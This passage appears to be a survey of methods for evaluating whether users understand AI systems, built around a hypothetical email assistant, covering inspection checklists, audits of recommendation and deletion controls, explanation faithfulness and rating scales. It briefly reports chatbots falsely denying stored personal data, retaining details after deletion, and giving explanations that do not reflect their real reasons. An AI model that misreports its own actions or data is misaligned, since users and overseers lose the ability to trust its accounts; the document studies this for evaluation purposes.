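Microsoft also accepts a later reminder that asks the user to reconfirm, or an explanation in the help pages. An inspector could therefore mark "Always allow" as meeting guideline 16 because of a help page that the owner never opens. For an action that can destroy mail, the inspector should require feedforward.

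To test the guidelines, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 practitioners with experience in human-computer interaction and assigned each a feature in one of 20 popular products. The practitioners looked for places where the product applied or violated each guideline. After the researchers cleaned the data, 785 examples remained: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. Guideline 11 was among the most often violated. One evaluator found that an email product listed the factors behind its importance filter but did not make clear whether they all counted equally.

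The evaluators confused guideline 1 with guideline 2 or 11 in 13 cases, so the researchers reworded all three. In another 20 cases, the evaluators marked a guideline as not applicable when the product had violated it. One evaluator, for example, did this after finding no settings for customising an autocomplete feature. Evaluators can easily mistake a missing explanation for an unnecessary one, so an inspection form should have separate boxes for "absent" and "not needed".

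This study supports the guidelines' relevance and led to clearer wording. It didn't test whether people understand a product better when its designers follow the guidelines. Some evaluators also found it hard to judge in a single session whether a product adapts cautiously, which is a serious limitation when inspecting an assistant that learns over months.

In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round that limitation. They drew 14 principles from 106 papers, and three evaluators applied them to nine products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code. The evaluators used each agent first as a newcomer and then as a returning user, which took about an hour and a half per agent. Results were worst for principles about behaviour over time. The 14 include setting accurate expectations and making the agent's intentions visible, but none corresponds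 to guideline 16. A team that inspected the mail assistant with only this newer list could learn a lot about how the agent presents its plans and still overlook what "Always allow" does.

"Show fewer like this" is a way of giving the assistant feedback, so a more specialised set of heuristics suits it. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) presents 11 heuristics for feedback features, such as whether users can find the control and whether its wording is clear. eBay staff used them to score 12 products on a four-point scale. The researchers left out a midpoint so that evaluators had to give either a favourable or an unfavourable score.

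### Checklists for explanations

Other lists cover only explanations. The XAI Question Bank, by Liao, Gruen and Miller, collects user questions of the kinds that Lim and Dey identified. An inspector can check whether and where the mail assistant answers each question. Hoffman and colleagues' goodness checklist has yes-or-no items for judging the explanation itself, such as whether it has enough detail.

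Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a satisfaction scale, where users rate statements about an explanation from 1 to 5. Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, say that most of this scale evaluates the information rather than anyone's understanding of the system. An expert's tick on a checklist is even weaker evidence of understanding, because the expert is not the one who has to use the explanation.

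### How much inspectors miss

Averaged over six of Nielsen's projects, a single evaluator found 35% of the known problems. Nielsen and Landauer modelled the benefit of adding more:

Problems found by *i* evaluators = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

Here N is the total number of problems and λ is the share that one evaluator finds. With their average λ of 0.34, three evaluators find 71% of the problems and five find 87%. More recent figures are lower. When Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, had experienced freelancers inspect two phone apps, individuals found an average of 18% of the problems in one app and 17% in the other. The formula predicts that groups of five would find about 63% and 61%, and the groups actually found 57% and 63%.

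Some problems are harder to find than others, but the formula treats them all as equally easy. If only one evaluator in ten would notice how broadly "Always allow" applies, a group of five has a 41% chance of catching the problem. Nielsen also reports that evaluators who find little else sometimes spot the hardest problems, so relying on the best evaluator alone doesn't work.

All these percentages are shares of the known problems, and nobody knows how many others remain. User tests provide an imperfect outside check. The Interaction Design Foundation's *Heuristic Evaluation (HE)* reports that Bailey and colleagues compared expert evaluation with user tests and concluded that 43% of the problems evaluators reported were not real, and that evaluators found only 21% of the genuine ones. The comparison is old, and later products may give different results.

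Evaluators also disagree. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that people who apply the same method to the same interface report markedly different problems. This was true of both novice and experienced evaluators, and of both cosmetic and severe problems. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports agreement ranging from 5% to 65% in this research. The usual calculation divides the number of problems that both of two evaluators list by the number of distinct problems that either lists. If each lists ten and they share three, agreement is 3 out of 17, or 18%. The result depends partly on who decides whether two differently worded entries describe the same problem.

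Evaluators still disagree when they watch users. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four evaluators the same four videotaped user tests. Together the evaluators detected 93 problems. All four found only 20% of these, and 46% were found by only one evaluator each.

Disagreement among inspectors makes a report of no problems less reliable than a report that lists some. If one of five inspectors writes that the "Always allow" prompt names no folders, the other four can look at the prompt and confirm it. An inspector who works alone and reports no problems may have missed them, and the report gives others no specific finding to check.

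### Language models as inspectors

Language models can inspect screenshots in seconds, so several teams have compared them with experts. The table shows how many of the problems found by the experts were also found by the models.

| Study | Model | Experts' problems that the model also found | Share of the model's reports that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* | GPT-4o | 21% of 66 | 24% |
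| Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), *Will AI also replace inspectors?* | GPT-4o | 33% of 72 | 18% |
| Campos and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% of 72 | 17% |

Zhong and colleagues report a much better result. GPT-4 found 73% and 77% of the problems in their two apps, more than the groups of five experts did. But they scored GPT-4 against a list that included every valid problem it had reported, which raises its share. About a third of GPT-4's reports, 95 in all, described things the researchers judged not to be problems, including some about the phone's own Wi-Fi icon. The experts made 9 such reports.

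Low overlap between what human inspectors and models find can be useful. In the study by Campos and colleagues, the two models found 55 genuine defects in a prototype for children's intensive care that the four human inspectors had all missed. Together, the inspectors and Gemini found 84% of all known defects, against 57% for the inspectors alone.

The problems that the models miss matter more here. Guerino and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on visual design than on flexibility and control. Similarly, in Zhong and colleagues' study, GPT-4 found 11 of the 19 problems with user control and freedom across both apps, while the experts found 15. When inspecting the mail assistant, such a model might criticise the spacing around "Always allow" but overlook the lack of an undo.

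Sorting true reports from false ones also takes judgement. Campos and colleagues discarded one inspector's comment that the purpose of a screen "was not clear" because it was too general to count as a defect. In an inspection for understandability, that comment would be worth following up.

Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the rates are probably out of date. Newer work has moved from screenshots to agents that operate the interface. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces*, Gao, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent build 879 working copies of popular websites and then 1,707 damaged versions, each of which broke a principle such as feedback or reversibility. Training on comparisons between versions improved three models' ability to tell better from worse by 22.6% on a standard measure. People sometimes found the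 comparison hard too. When three of the researchers inspected a sample without knowing which sites were damaged, all three judged the damaged version less usable in only 75% of cases.

A team can also plant defects to test how well inspectors find them, without knowing how many defects the system has in total. For example, it could remove the list of folders from one version of a permission prompt and count how many of its inspectors, human or AI, notice.

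A model's consistency is separate from its accuracy. *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) ran GPT-4o repeatedly on the same material. The runs agreed 84% of the time on whether an issue was present, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.50. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. The runs gave the same severity rating just 56% of the time, so a team should not rely on a single run to decide which faults to fix first.

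### Language models as simulated users

A language model can also stand in for the user. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), researchers showed models a screenshot and a task, and a model prompted to act as facilitator asked which control they would use next and why. The facilitator told simulated users to think again if they got stuck, but a real user has no facilitator and may just press the nearest button.

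Comparisons with people give reasons for caution. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) reports simulations of twelve real studies of where people click first on a page. The models' clicks and the reasons they gave for them were misleading, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the models' word associations and the way people think. Giving the models personas made only a superficial difference. The mismatch is a particular risk with "Always allow", because a model may connect the label with a broad permission that a hurried owner would not have in mind.

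Simulated users are also too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users volunteered more information at the start, objected less when things went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), whose human participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, likewise concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

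The gap is especially relevant when an agent does something useful without permission. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, found that the trust scores language models gave an agent mostly followed how well it did the work. In their separate study of 30 people, however, trust fell sharply after the agent once took more or less initiative than they wanted, even when the result was correct. A simulated owner might therefore approve of a well-chosen deletion from the archive that would alarm a real owner.

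### What an inspection can settle

Inspectors can reliably identify missing or hidden information without testing users. For example, they may find that no screen shows how long "Always allow" lasts, or that the only list of folders is on a help page four clicks away. A team that fixes these faults before user testing avoids wasting participants' time on a prompt that nobody could have understood.

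Even when a prompt is complete and visible, an inspector can only predict whether owners will understand it. One inspector might write "owners will think this covers only junk", but the research on agreement suggests that another could easily predict something different. The first prediction should be tested with owners, and so should the opposite one, that the wording is clear enough.

Inspectors can also catch contradictions. If the prompt mentions only the junk folder but the settings page lists all mail, at least one of them is wrong. To find out which, someone has to run the assistant and see what it deletes.

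## Checking the system's statements against its behaviour

If the "Always allow" prompt mentions only the junk folder, an evaluator can check whether the assistant deletes messages only from there by putting marked messages in every folder of a test mailbox, pressing the button and seeing which ones disappear. This check should come before any test with users. People who read a clear but false prompt will confidently give wrong answers about what the assistant will do, and an evaluator who uses the prompt as the answer key will mark those answers correct.

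### How to audit a control

"Show fewer like this" is harder to check because its effects unfold over weeks. The evaluator needs two copies of a mailbox with the same history and the same incoming mail, and presses the button in only one. Since an agent can behave differently on each run, the evaluator repeats this with many pairs of mailboxes and then compares how many similar newsletters reach the inbox:

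Share prevented = 1 − (rate with the press / rate without it)

If 40 similar newsletters per 1,000 messages get through when the user doesn't press the button and 10 get through when the user does, pressing it prevented 75% of them. The evaluator should also count how many invoices from the same sender go missing.

When identical copies are impossible, an auditor can compare changes over time. *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026) did this for opt-outs from marketing calls and messages, which tend to die down anyway. With O for the average contact in the group that opted out and C for the group that did not, the effect is:

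(O after − C after) − (O before − C before)

Suppose both groups start with ten calls a week, and the opt-out group falls to four while the other group falls to seven. The opt-out accounts for three of the six fewer calls, but a before-and-after comparison would attribute all six to it. In the actual study, none of the opt-out mechanisms completely stopped follow-up texts.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

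In 2022 the non-profit Mozilla published *Does this button work?*, a report on an experiment testing whether YouTube's feedback buttons work. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension, which for most of them added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos.

In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. In four of them, pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals. In a placebo group, the button did nothing, which showed how many similar videos people would see anyway. The last group had no extra button.

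Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a machine-learning model estimated it for the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

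According to The Independent, YouTube objected that its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. It also said that Mozilla had not taken account of how YouTube's systems work. *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022) quotes a YouTube help page that offered users several ways to "influence" recommendations, which even a button that prevents 11% of unwanted videos does to some extent.

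Mozilla applied a stricter standard. It expected the buttons to prevent unwanted recommendations, though it conceded that one press need not suppress a whole topic. The two sides could therefore agree on the data and still disagree about whether the buttons work. To avoid this, an auditor should turn the label into a specific prediction before collecting data. If the label is too vague for that, the auditor should report the vagueness as a fault.

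### Recent audits of recommendation controls

TikTok's "Not Interested" button did better in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tested it with software-controlled accounts. The researchers recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok while it watched videos, then replayed that data from new accounts to give them the same viewing history, much like the copied mailboxes.

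In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feeds of cloned accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history.

Marking cut cooking videos by 84% compared with watching them, and by 70% compared with skipping them, which someone tired of cooking would probably do anyway. Marking clearly reduced videos on the topic more than skipping did in 10 of the 15 runs, which covered cooking, fitness and sports betting.

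Some accounts then stopped marking videos and went back to watching them. In 5 of the 15 runs, these accounts soon saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept marking. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, asks what should happen when a user's instruction conflicts with their later behaviour. Facebook now lets people describe their interests in their own words, but Meta combines these descriptions with other signals. To test the mail assistant, an auditor could press "Show fewer like this", open the next newsletter that gets through, and see whether the others return.

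These results do not show that TikTok's button is better than YouTube's. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts marked every video they classified as on topic, while the Mozilla volunteers who used the button rejected about five videos on average. Kaplan and colleagues also warn that real people are less persistent than these accounts and that TikTok may change its algorithm. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits of the platform were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. An audit of the mail assistant would also need repeating whenever the provider replaces the model.

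### Delete buttons and what survives them

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) found ways to delete data in 27 of 30 AI products. However, a control can exist without working, and a confirmation message does not prove that it works. *PrivAudit* (2026), which compares websites' privacy policies with the cookies they set, notes that a site can pass on an opt-out signal correctly while data collection continues.

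In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested deletion in five chatbots that remember users between conversations. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each and mentioned the details in ordinary chats. The details were unusual, so a chatbot was unlikely to guess them. They then deleted the chat history and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail directly.

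ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of replies, Copilot in 23.8%, Replika in 13.4% and Claude in 0.6%. Gemini never gave it in this test, but all five chatbots disclosed something after deletion in at least one of the study's conditions. The study used free accounts in June and July 2026, and paid or later versions may behave differently.

Deleted information can survive in a summary. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving an agent a secret code, letting the software copy it into a summary, and deleting the original record. When asked for the code, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced it in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had not received the code never produced it, which rules out guessing.

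The researchers deliberately left the summary in place, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in products. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the record reduced recovery to zero. The researchers also found that a scoring program could miss the code when the model revealed it in an unexpected format, so an auditor who finds no leaks should read some of the raw replies.

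### Whether an explanation gives the real reason

NIST's accuracy principle requires an explanation of a single output to correctly identify what caused it. Researchers call this property explanation correctness, faithfulness or fidelity. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend checking it before running user studies.

In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes the factors that an explanation cites and sees whether the output changes too. The explanation for deleting the water bill was "You never open mail from this sender." In this example, the mail assistant gives each message a junk score from 0 to 1 and deletes anything that scores 0.5 or more. The table shows invented results for four versions of the bill.

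| Version of the bill | Junk score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | Deleted |
| Same text, but from a sender whose mail the owner opens | 0.88 | Deleted |
| Same sender, without the word "offer" | 0.31 | Kept |
| Same sender, with neutral text throughout | 0.35 | Kept |

The explanation is wrong. Changing the sender, the factor it cites, lowers the score by only 0.04, while removing "offer" lowers it by 0.61 and prevents the bill from being deleted. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish between comprehensive explanations, which include every critical factor, and sufficient ones, which identify a minimal set of factors that produces the same output. This explanation is not comprehensive, because it omits "offer", or sufficient, because the sender alone does not get the bill deleted.

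Many explanation methods give every factor an importance score. Evaluators test these scores by removing factors in order of their supposed importance and measuring how quickly the prediction degrades. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who also tested how correctness affects users' predictions, warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the results can depend on how the evaluator alters the input. Suppose an email assistant deletes a bill as junk because it contains the word "offer". If the evaluator blanks the whole subject line, the assistant may treat the message as junk just because the subject is missing. If "offer" appears in both the subject and the body, the assistant may still delete the message when the word is removed from only one of them.

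The other main approach is to compare the explanation with a known ground truth. Real data seldom come with one, so evaluators usually create artificial data in which they control the relevant features. They might train a mail sorter on invented messages where three particular words mark a message as junk. If an explanation highlights four words, including two of those three, the standard scores are:

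- **Precision:** 2/4 = 0.50, the share of highlighted words that are relevant.
- **Recall:** 2/3 = 0.67, the share of relevant words that the explanation highlights.
- **Intersection over union:** 2/5 = 0.40, the overlap divided by all the words in either set.

Here the evaluator knows which words determined the labels but not necessarily which ones the model learned to use. Baer and colleagues point out that even a highly accurate model may rely on something else. Suppose all the invented junk also came from one address, and the sorter learned to recognise that address. An explanation that names the address would then be correct. It would pass a perturbation test, because changing the address changes the result, but it would fail the comparison with the three words.

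The opposite can happen if the sorter uses both the address and the words, and either is enough to mark a message as junk. An explanation that highlights the three words would match the ground truth perfectly, but removing them would not change the result. When the two methods disagree, averaging their scores would hide the cause, so the evaluator should vary the address and the words separately to find out which the sorter uses.

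### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary prose, but a reason such as "this looked promotional" does not identify a particular word to remove. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), by Chen and colleagues, proposed judging such an explanation by the predictions it supports. The test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
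2. The evaluator prepares related questions.
3. A reader uses the original question, answer and explanation to infer what the model would answer to each related question, or reports that they cannot tell.
4. The evaluator puts the related questions to the model and compares its answers with the reader's predictions.

Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability, though the reader's task is forward simulation with altered inputs. They score explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's answers, leaving out cases where the reader could not tell. Generality is how wide a range of other inputs the explanation helps with.

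For example, the mail assistant might explain a deletion with "This is an advert from a shop you haven't used for a year." A reader might use that to predict what the assistant will do with six of ten new messages. If five of the six predictions are right, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. An explanation such as "I considered several factors" would support hardly any predictions, so it could not be useful even if it were true.

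Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied this kind of test to yes-or-no questions that required some factual reasoning. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 explained their answers. Human participants and two language models acting as judges then predicted how the models would answer related questions, first without the explanations and then with them. The explanations improved accuracy for both people and judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, the weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 0.30 on average and the stronger judge's by about 0.15.

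The improvement also depended on how the researchers wrote the related questions. When they added helpful facts to a question, the stronger judge scored 0.627 without an explanation and the weaker one scored 0.405, so the stronger judge had less room to improve. A score of 0.405 is worse than tossing a coin, presumably because judges could decline to guess. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from judges guessing more often once they had an explanation.

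The explanations may also have helped by teaching facts about the world. In one pair of questions, the first is whether a cheetah could outrun a car and the second is whether it could outrun a sports car. An explanation that gives the cheetah's top speed would help a reader answer the second question correctly, and the model would probably answer it correctly too. The reader could then predict the model's answer without learning anything about how the model works. A fairer test would include questions the model gets wrong, or questions of policy such as which mail to delete, where general knowledge helps less.

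Hong and Roth compared explanations written after the answer with step-by-step reasoning that led up to it. The reasoning gave no clear advantage. For the weaker judge, the average gain was 0.302 with the reasoning and 0.315 with the explanations. Visible reasoning is an incomplete record of what a model computes.

### What chatbots report about their own features

Users also ask chatbots about the product itself, such as what information it keeps or which folders it can reach. A language model does not automatically have information about the settings of the software around it, and its training data may describe an older version of the product. Evaluators can ask about each feature in several ways and compare the answers with the settings and with what the product does.

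There is little recent evidence on how accurate these answers are, but the study by Jarin and colleagues provides some on answers about memory. Before the full deletion, they deleted only the chat history and compared three ways of finding out what each chatbot had stored. The table gives the share of the invented personal details that each method revealed after ordinary chats.

| Chatbot | List of memories shown to the user | Reply to "What do you remember about me?" | Questions about each detail |
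|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

A short reply to a general question isn't necessarily false, since the chatbot may be giving only highlights. But a user who relies on it to decide what to delete will miss many details. Claude's visible list contained as many details as direct questioning revealed, so its users would do better to read the list than to ask the general question.

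Copilot also falsely denied having stored a user's birth date when asked directly, but later disclosed it in reply to a different kind of prompt. This single case shows that a denial is poor evidence that the information is absent, but not how often this happens. Similarly, if the mail assistant falsely claimed that it could not reach the archive, an owner who believed it would have no reason to check the archive before pressing "Always allow".

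### Self-explanations as evidence

The best argument for taking a system's self-explanations seriously is that they can help users predict what it will do. An owner deciding whether to press a button in an email assistant needs to know what will happen to the mail, but does not need to know how the model computes its output. An explanation that makes the owner's predictions more accurate is useful even if it leaves out most of that computation. It can also answer a question about a particular message, which no manual could anticipate.

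However, a model can give a convincing reason that played no part in its decision. Hong and Roth cite earlier work by Atanasova and colleagues and by Madsen and colleagues as evidence that explanations can fail to match the process that produced the answer. Accuracy can also improve on average while serious errors remain in rare cases. An assistant might correctly explain why it deleted thousands of newsletters and still give a false reason for deleting one tax letter. The owner could not tell from the wording which explanation was false.

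This objection is decisive when a system's explanation of itself is the only evidence about an action the user cannot undo, but it is weaker when someone can check the explanation. An evaluator can ask the assistant what "Always allow" will do, turn the answer into predictions about 100 varied messages, and run the assistant on a copy of the mailbox. If 95 predictions are correct, mailbox owners have some reason to consult the assistant about similar messages until the next update. Five errors would still be too many for permanent deletion, so the list of folders in the permission prompt should come directly from the software's permission settings, not from a language model.

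## Questionnaires, factual questions and users' own descriptions

Once an audit has established what "Always allow" does, the easiest way for an evaluator to find out whether owners know this is to ask them. Owners can rate how well they understand the assistant, answer factual questions about it, or describe in their own words what the button does. The same person often seems well informed by one method and badly informed by another.

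### The main rating scales

A rating scale is a set of statements, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give", that users mark from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers usually average the marks into a single score. The table compares four scales that are relevant to understandability.

| Scale | Statements | What users rate | How its designers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
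| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | 7 in the 2023 version | Whether an explanation is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful | 35 specialists judged a draft; 8 volunteers rated good and bad explanations |
| System Causability Scale | 10 | The quality of an explanation and of the way the system presents it | An evaluation in medicine was still under way at publication |
| Subjective Information Processing Awareness (SIPA) | 6 | How far the system lets them perceive, understand and predict its information processing | Checks of reliability and of links with trust and usefulness |
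| Perceived System Predictability | 6 | How well they feel able to predict the system | Expert review, interviews and two studies of 200 people each |

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) reports two tests of the satisfaction scale. At a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then used the scale to rate explanations of things like cruise control. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, not statistically significant by the usual threshold.

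The bad explanations were sparse and padded with irrelevant details, and some of their statements were wrong. The test therefore doesn't show whether users would give a low rating to an explanation that is clear, detailed and false. A prompt falsely stating that "Always allow" covers only the junk folder might score very well. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which contains the revised scale, acknowledges that people may report satisfaction when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

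*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale as a quick tool inspired by the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about ease of use. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* that the designers of both scales aimed for brevity rather than absolute validity. Some of the System Causability Scale's ten statements fit awkwardly outside medicine. For example, *APOLLO* (2024), a study of warnings about phishing emails, included a statement about not needing further references such as medical guidelines. Another statement is about something one user can hardly know, whether most people would learn to understand the explanations very quickly. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) describes an Italian version, for which the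 researchers dropped the eighth statement and reworded three others in response to expert reviews.

*Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness* (Schrills, Sieger and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the system rather than the explanation. The scale, SIPA, was very reliable, meaning that people's answers to its statements were consistent with one another, and Schrills and colleagues found no benefit from a plain-language version. But reliability does not show that people understand the system, because owners who are all wrong about the archive can still give perfectly consistent answers about how well they understand the assistant.

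Users can also misunderstand the words in an explanation. Rossberg and colleagues built two scales, one with eight statements and one with nine, to measure whether people understand the inputs named in an explanation. In their example, an applicant who is refused a loan can make sense of "low income" more easily than "low character". In the mail assistant, "low sender reputation" might be similarly hard to understand.

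### How little researchers share their instruments

It is hard to compare the mail assistant's scores with those of other products, because most studies don't use the same scales. Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, reviewed 73 papers that tested explanations with users and found that they evaluated 30 different qualities. Only 19 of the papers (26%) used an instrument that appeared in at least one of the others. The rest wrote their own questions or adapted them from a single earlier study. The review left out chatbots, robots and systems that work on images, so it doesn't show whether researchers in those areas are more consistent.

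Papers that name the same scale may use different versions of it. Four of the papers used Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale, and Kim and colleagues report that none used its original form. That is a little harsh, because the "original" they describe, with nine statements and three possible answers, matches the draft on which the 35 specialists voted. Two of the four papers used eight statements and a five-point scale, which looks like the draft without its confusing statement. But a third used five statements and a seven-point scale, and the fourth gave no details. SIPA also varies in length. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) used six statements to compare displays on a robot's head, while *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) gave nine to people working with a chatbot.

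Researchers keep publishing new scales. Those in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, by Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, measure how transparent a technology seems and how much transparency its users want. In *Assessing AI Explainability*, Kibria, Kucirka and Mostafa (2025) wrote a 13-statement scale for a tool that predicts postpartum depression, and 20 clinicians gave the tool an average of 4.56 out of 5. Without another tool rated on the same scale, we can't tell whether that score is unusual.

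### Ratings and correct predictions

The newest of the four main scales, from *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), has the best evidence on whether users' ratings reflect their knowledge. The researchers started with 60 candidate statements. Six experts reviewed them, and 25 crowd workers rephrased statements in their own words to expose unclear ones. That left twelve, which the researchers cut to six after a study with 200 people. The final statements cover whether users have seen enough of the system's behaviour, detect reasons and a consistent pattern in it, and can predict it overall.

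In that study, people rated fictional systems that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. Ratings differed clearly between more and less predictable systems, but participants did not notice subtler differences. The scale can therefore detect real differences in predictability when people have no other information to judge by.

Schuff and colleagues then ran a second study with a working program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It adds up a score for each word and ignores how the words combine, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. The 200 participants were in eight groups of 25:

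- Six groups saw the program without any randomness. They got no explanation, a heatmap that coloured the important words, or a bar chart of the same importance values. For each format, one group saw only fixed examples and another could also type in its own sentences.
- Two groups got no explanation and saw a version with random noise in the word scores, at a medium or a high level.

Every participant studied 20 labelled reviews, half of them labelled wrongly. They then predicted the program's labels for new sentences (a test of forward simulation) and filled in the questionnaires.

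The correlation between ratings and correct predictions was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The ratings therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in correctness. Different factors also affected the two measures.

| Comparison | Ratings of predictability | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap against bar chart | Higher with the heatmap | No significant difference |
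| Random noise against none | No significant difference | Fewer with noise |

Heatmaps and bar charts showed the same information, so the extra confidence came from the presentation. It is unclear whether the heatmap raised ratings or the bar chart lowered them. The noise result is more worrying because ratings did not fall significantly, even though the program had become harder to predict and two training sentences appeared more than once so that people could notice any inconsistency.

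Schuff and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, which allows curved relationships and adjusts for trust, time spent and several other factors. In that model, people with higher predictability ratings made moderately more correct predictions, while people who trusted the program more made fewer. Trust and predictability ratings tend to rise together, which may be why the simple correlation shows no link. SIPA ratings had no significant link with correctness even in this model. A predictability rating is therefore somewhat informative, but an evaluator who has only the rating cannot use it to identify the owners who know what the assistant will do.

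With 25 people in each noise group, the study could have missed a small drop in ratings. The program was also far simpler than a language model. Schuff and colleagues chose it so that the explanations would be true by design, which rules out misleading explanations as the cause of the mismatch.

They suspect that people relied on their own reading of each review and mistook that for knowledge of the program. It is easy to see that "I love the food at this place!" is positive, but people had no similar intuitions about the coloured shapes. Mail is like the reviews, because owners have firm views on what counts as junk. If an update made the assistant more erratic, their ratings might not reflect the change.

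### The illusion of explanatory depth

Schuff and colleagues connect their result with the illusion of explanatory depth, Rozenblit and Keil's term for people's overconfidence in their understanding of everyday objects. Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain a device or answer questions about it. The effect is weaker for plain facts, such as the names of capitals.

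*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes four likely causes. People overestimate how well they will remember what they have seen. They mistake knowing the names of the parts for knowing how the parts work. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, and they rarely practise giving one. An owner who can report that the assistant "looks at the sender and the wording" has named two parts, and may feel well informed without knowing which matters more or what happens when they conflict.

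Chromik and colleagues tested the illusion on AI by having people play private lenders on an invented lending platform. A table showed 16 loan requests, each with an AI prediction of the risk of default. Shading showed how much each detail, such as the applicant's credit history, had contributed to that prediction. The explanations covered one request at a time, so participants had to work out how the model behaved in general. The researchers observed 40 people in moderated sessions and ran the study again with 107 crowd workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it.

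Ratings may fall because the earlier ones were too high, or because a hard test discourages even people who understand the system well. Researchers need test scores to tell which. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), participants in this study did predict the model's decisions poorly in new cases. The paper argues that chatbots also encourage the illusion by giving fluent, confident answers that arrange reasons in a neat chain. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it with an experiment.

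*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes how an explanation gives users a feeling of understanding, which they then mistake for an ability to intervene. After reading fifty true reasons for deletions, an owner may feel able to steer the mail assistant with "Show fewer like this", even though none of the reasons mentioned it. The paper also describes users who skip explanations after a few weeks because they think they already know how the assistant works. These users would probably give high ratings in a survey.

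### Factual questions

Factual questions have right answers, so users can't score higher just by being confident. To test whether users understand an "Always allow" option, the evaluator could ask which folders the permission covers, how long it lasts and whether deleted mail can be recovered. The evaluator should take the correct answers from the audit, not from the permission prompt.

Some of the questions should cover what the prompt leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on what four kinds of explanation of a machine-learning model stated and on what they left unspecified. Participants understood the stated information in the explanations they found easiest, but did badly on the unstated information. A description of the model's architecture was so complex that participants found it hard to understand and, oddly, short of detail. *Leveraging Complementary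 AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) concludes that people are especially likely to misread an explanation if they struggle to see what is missing from it.

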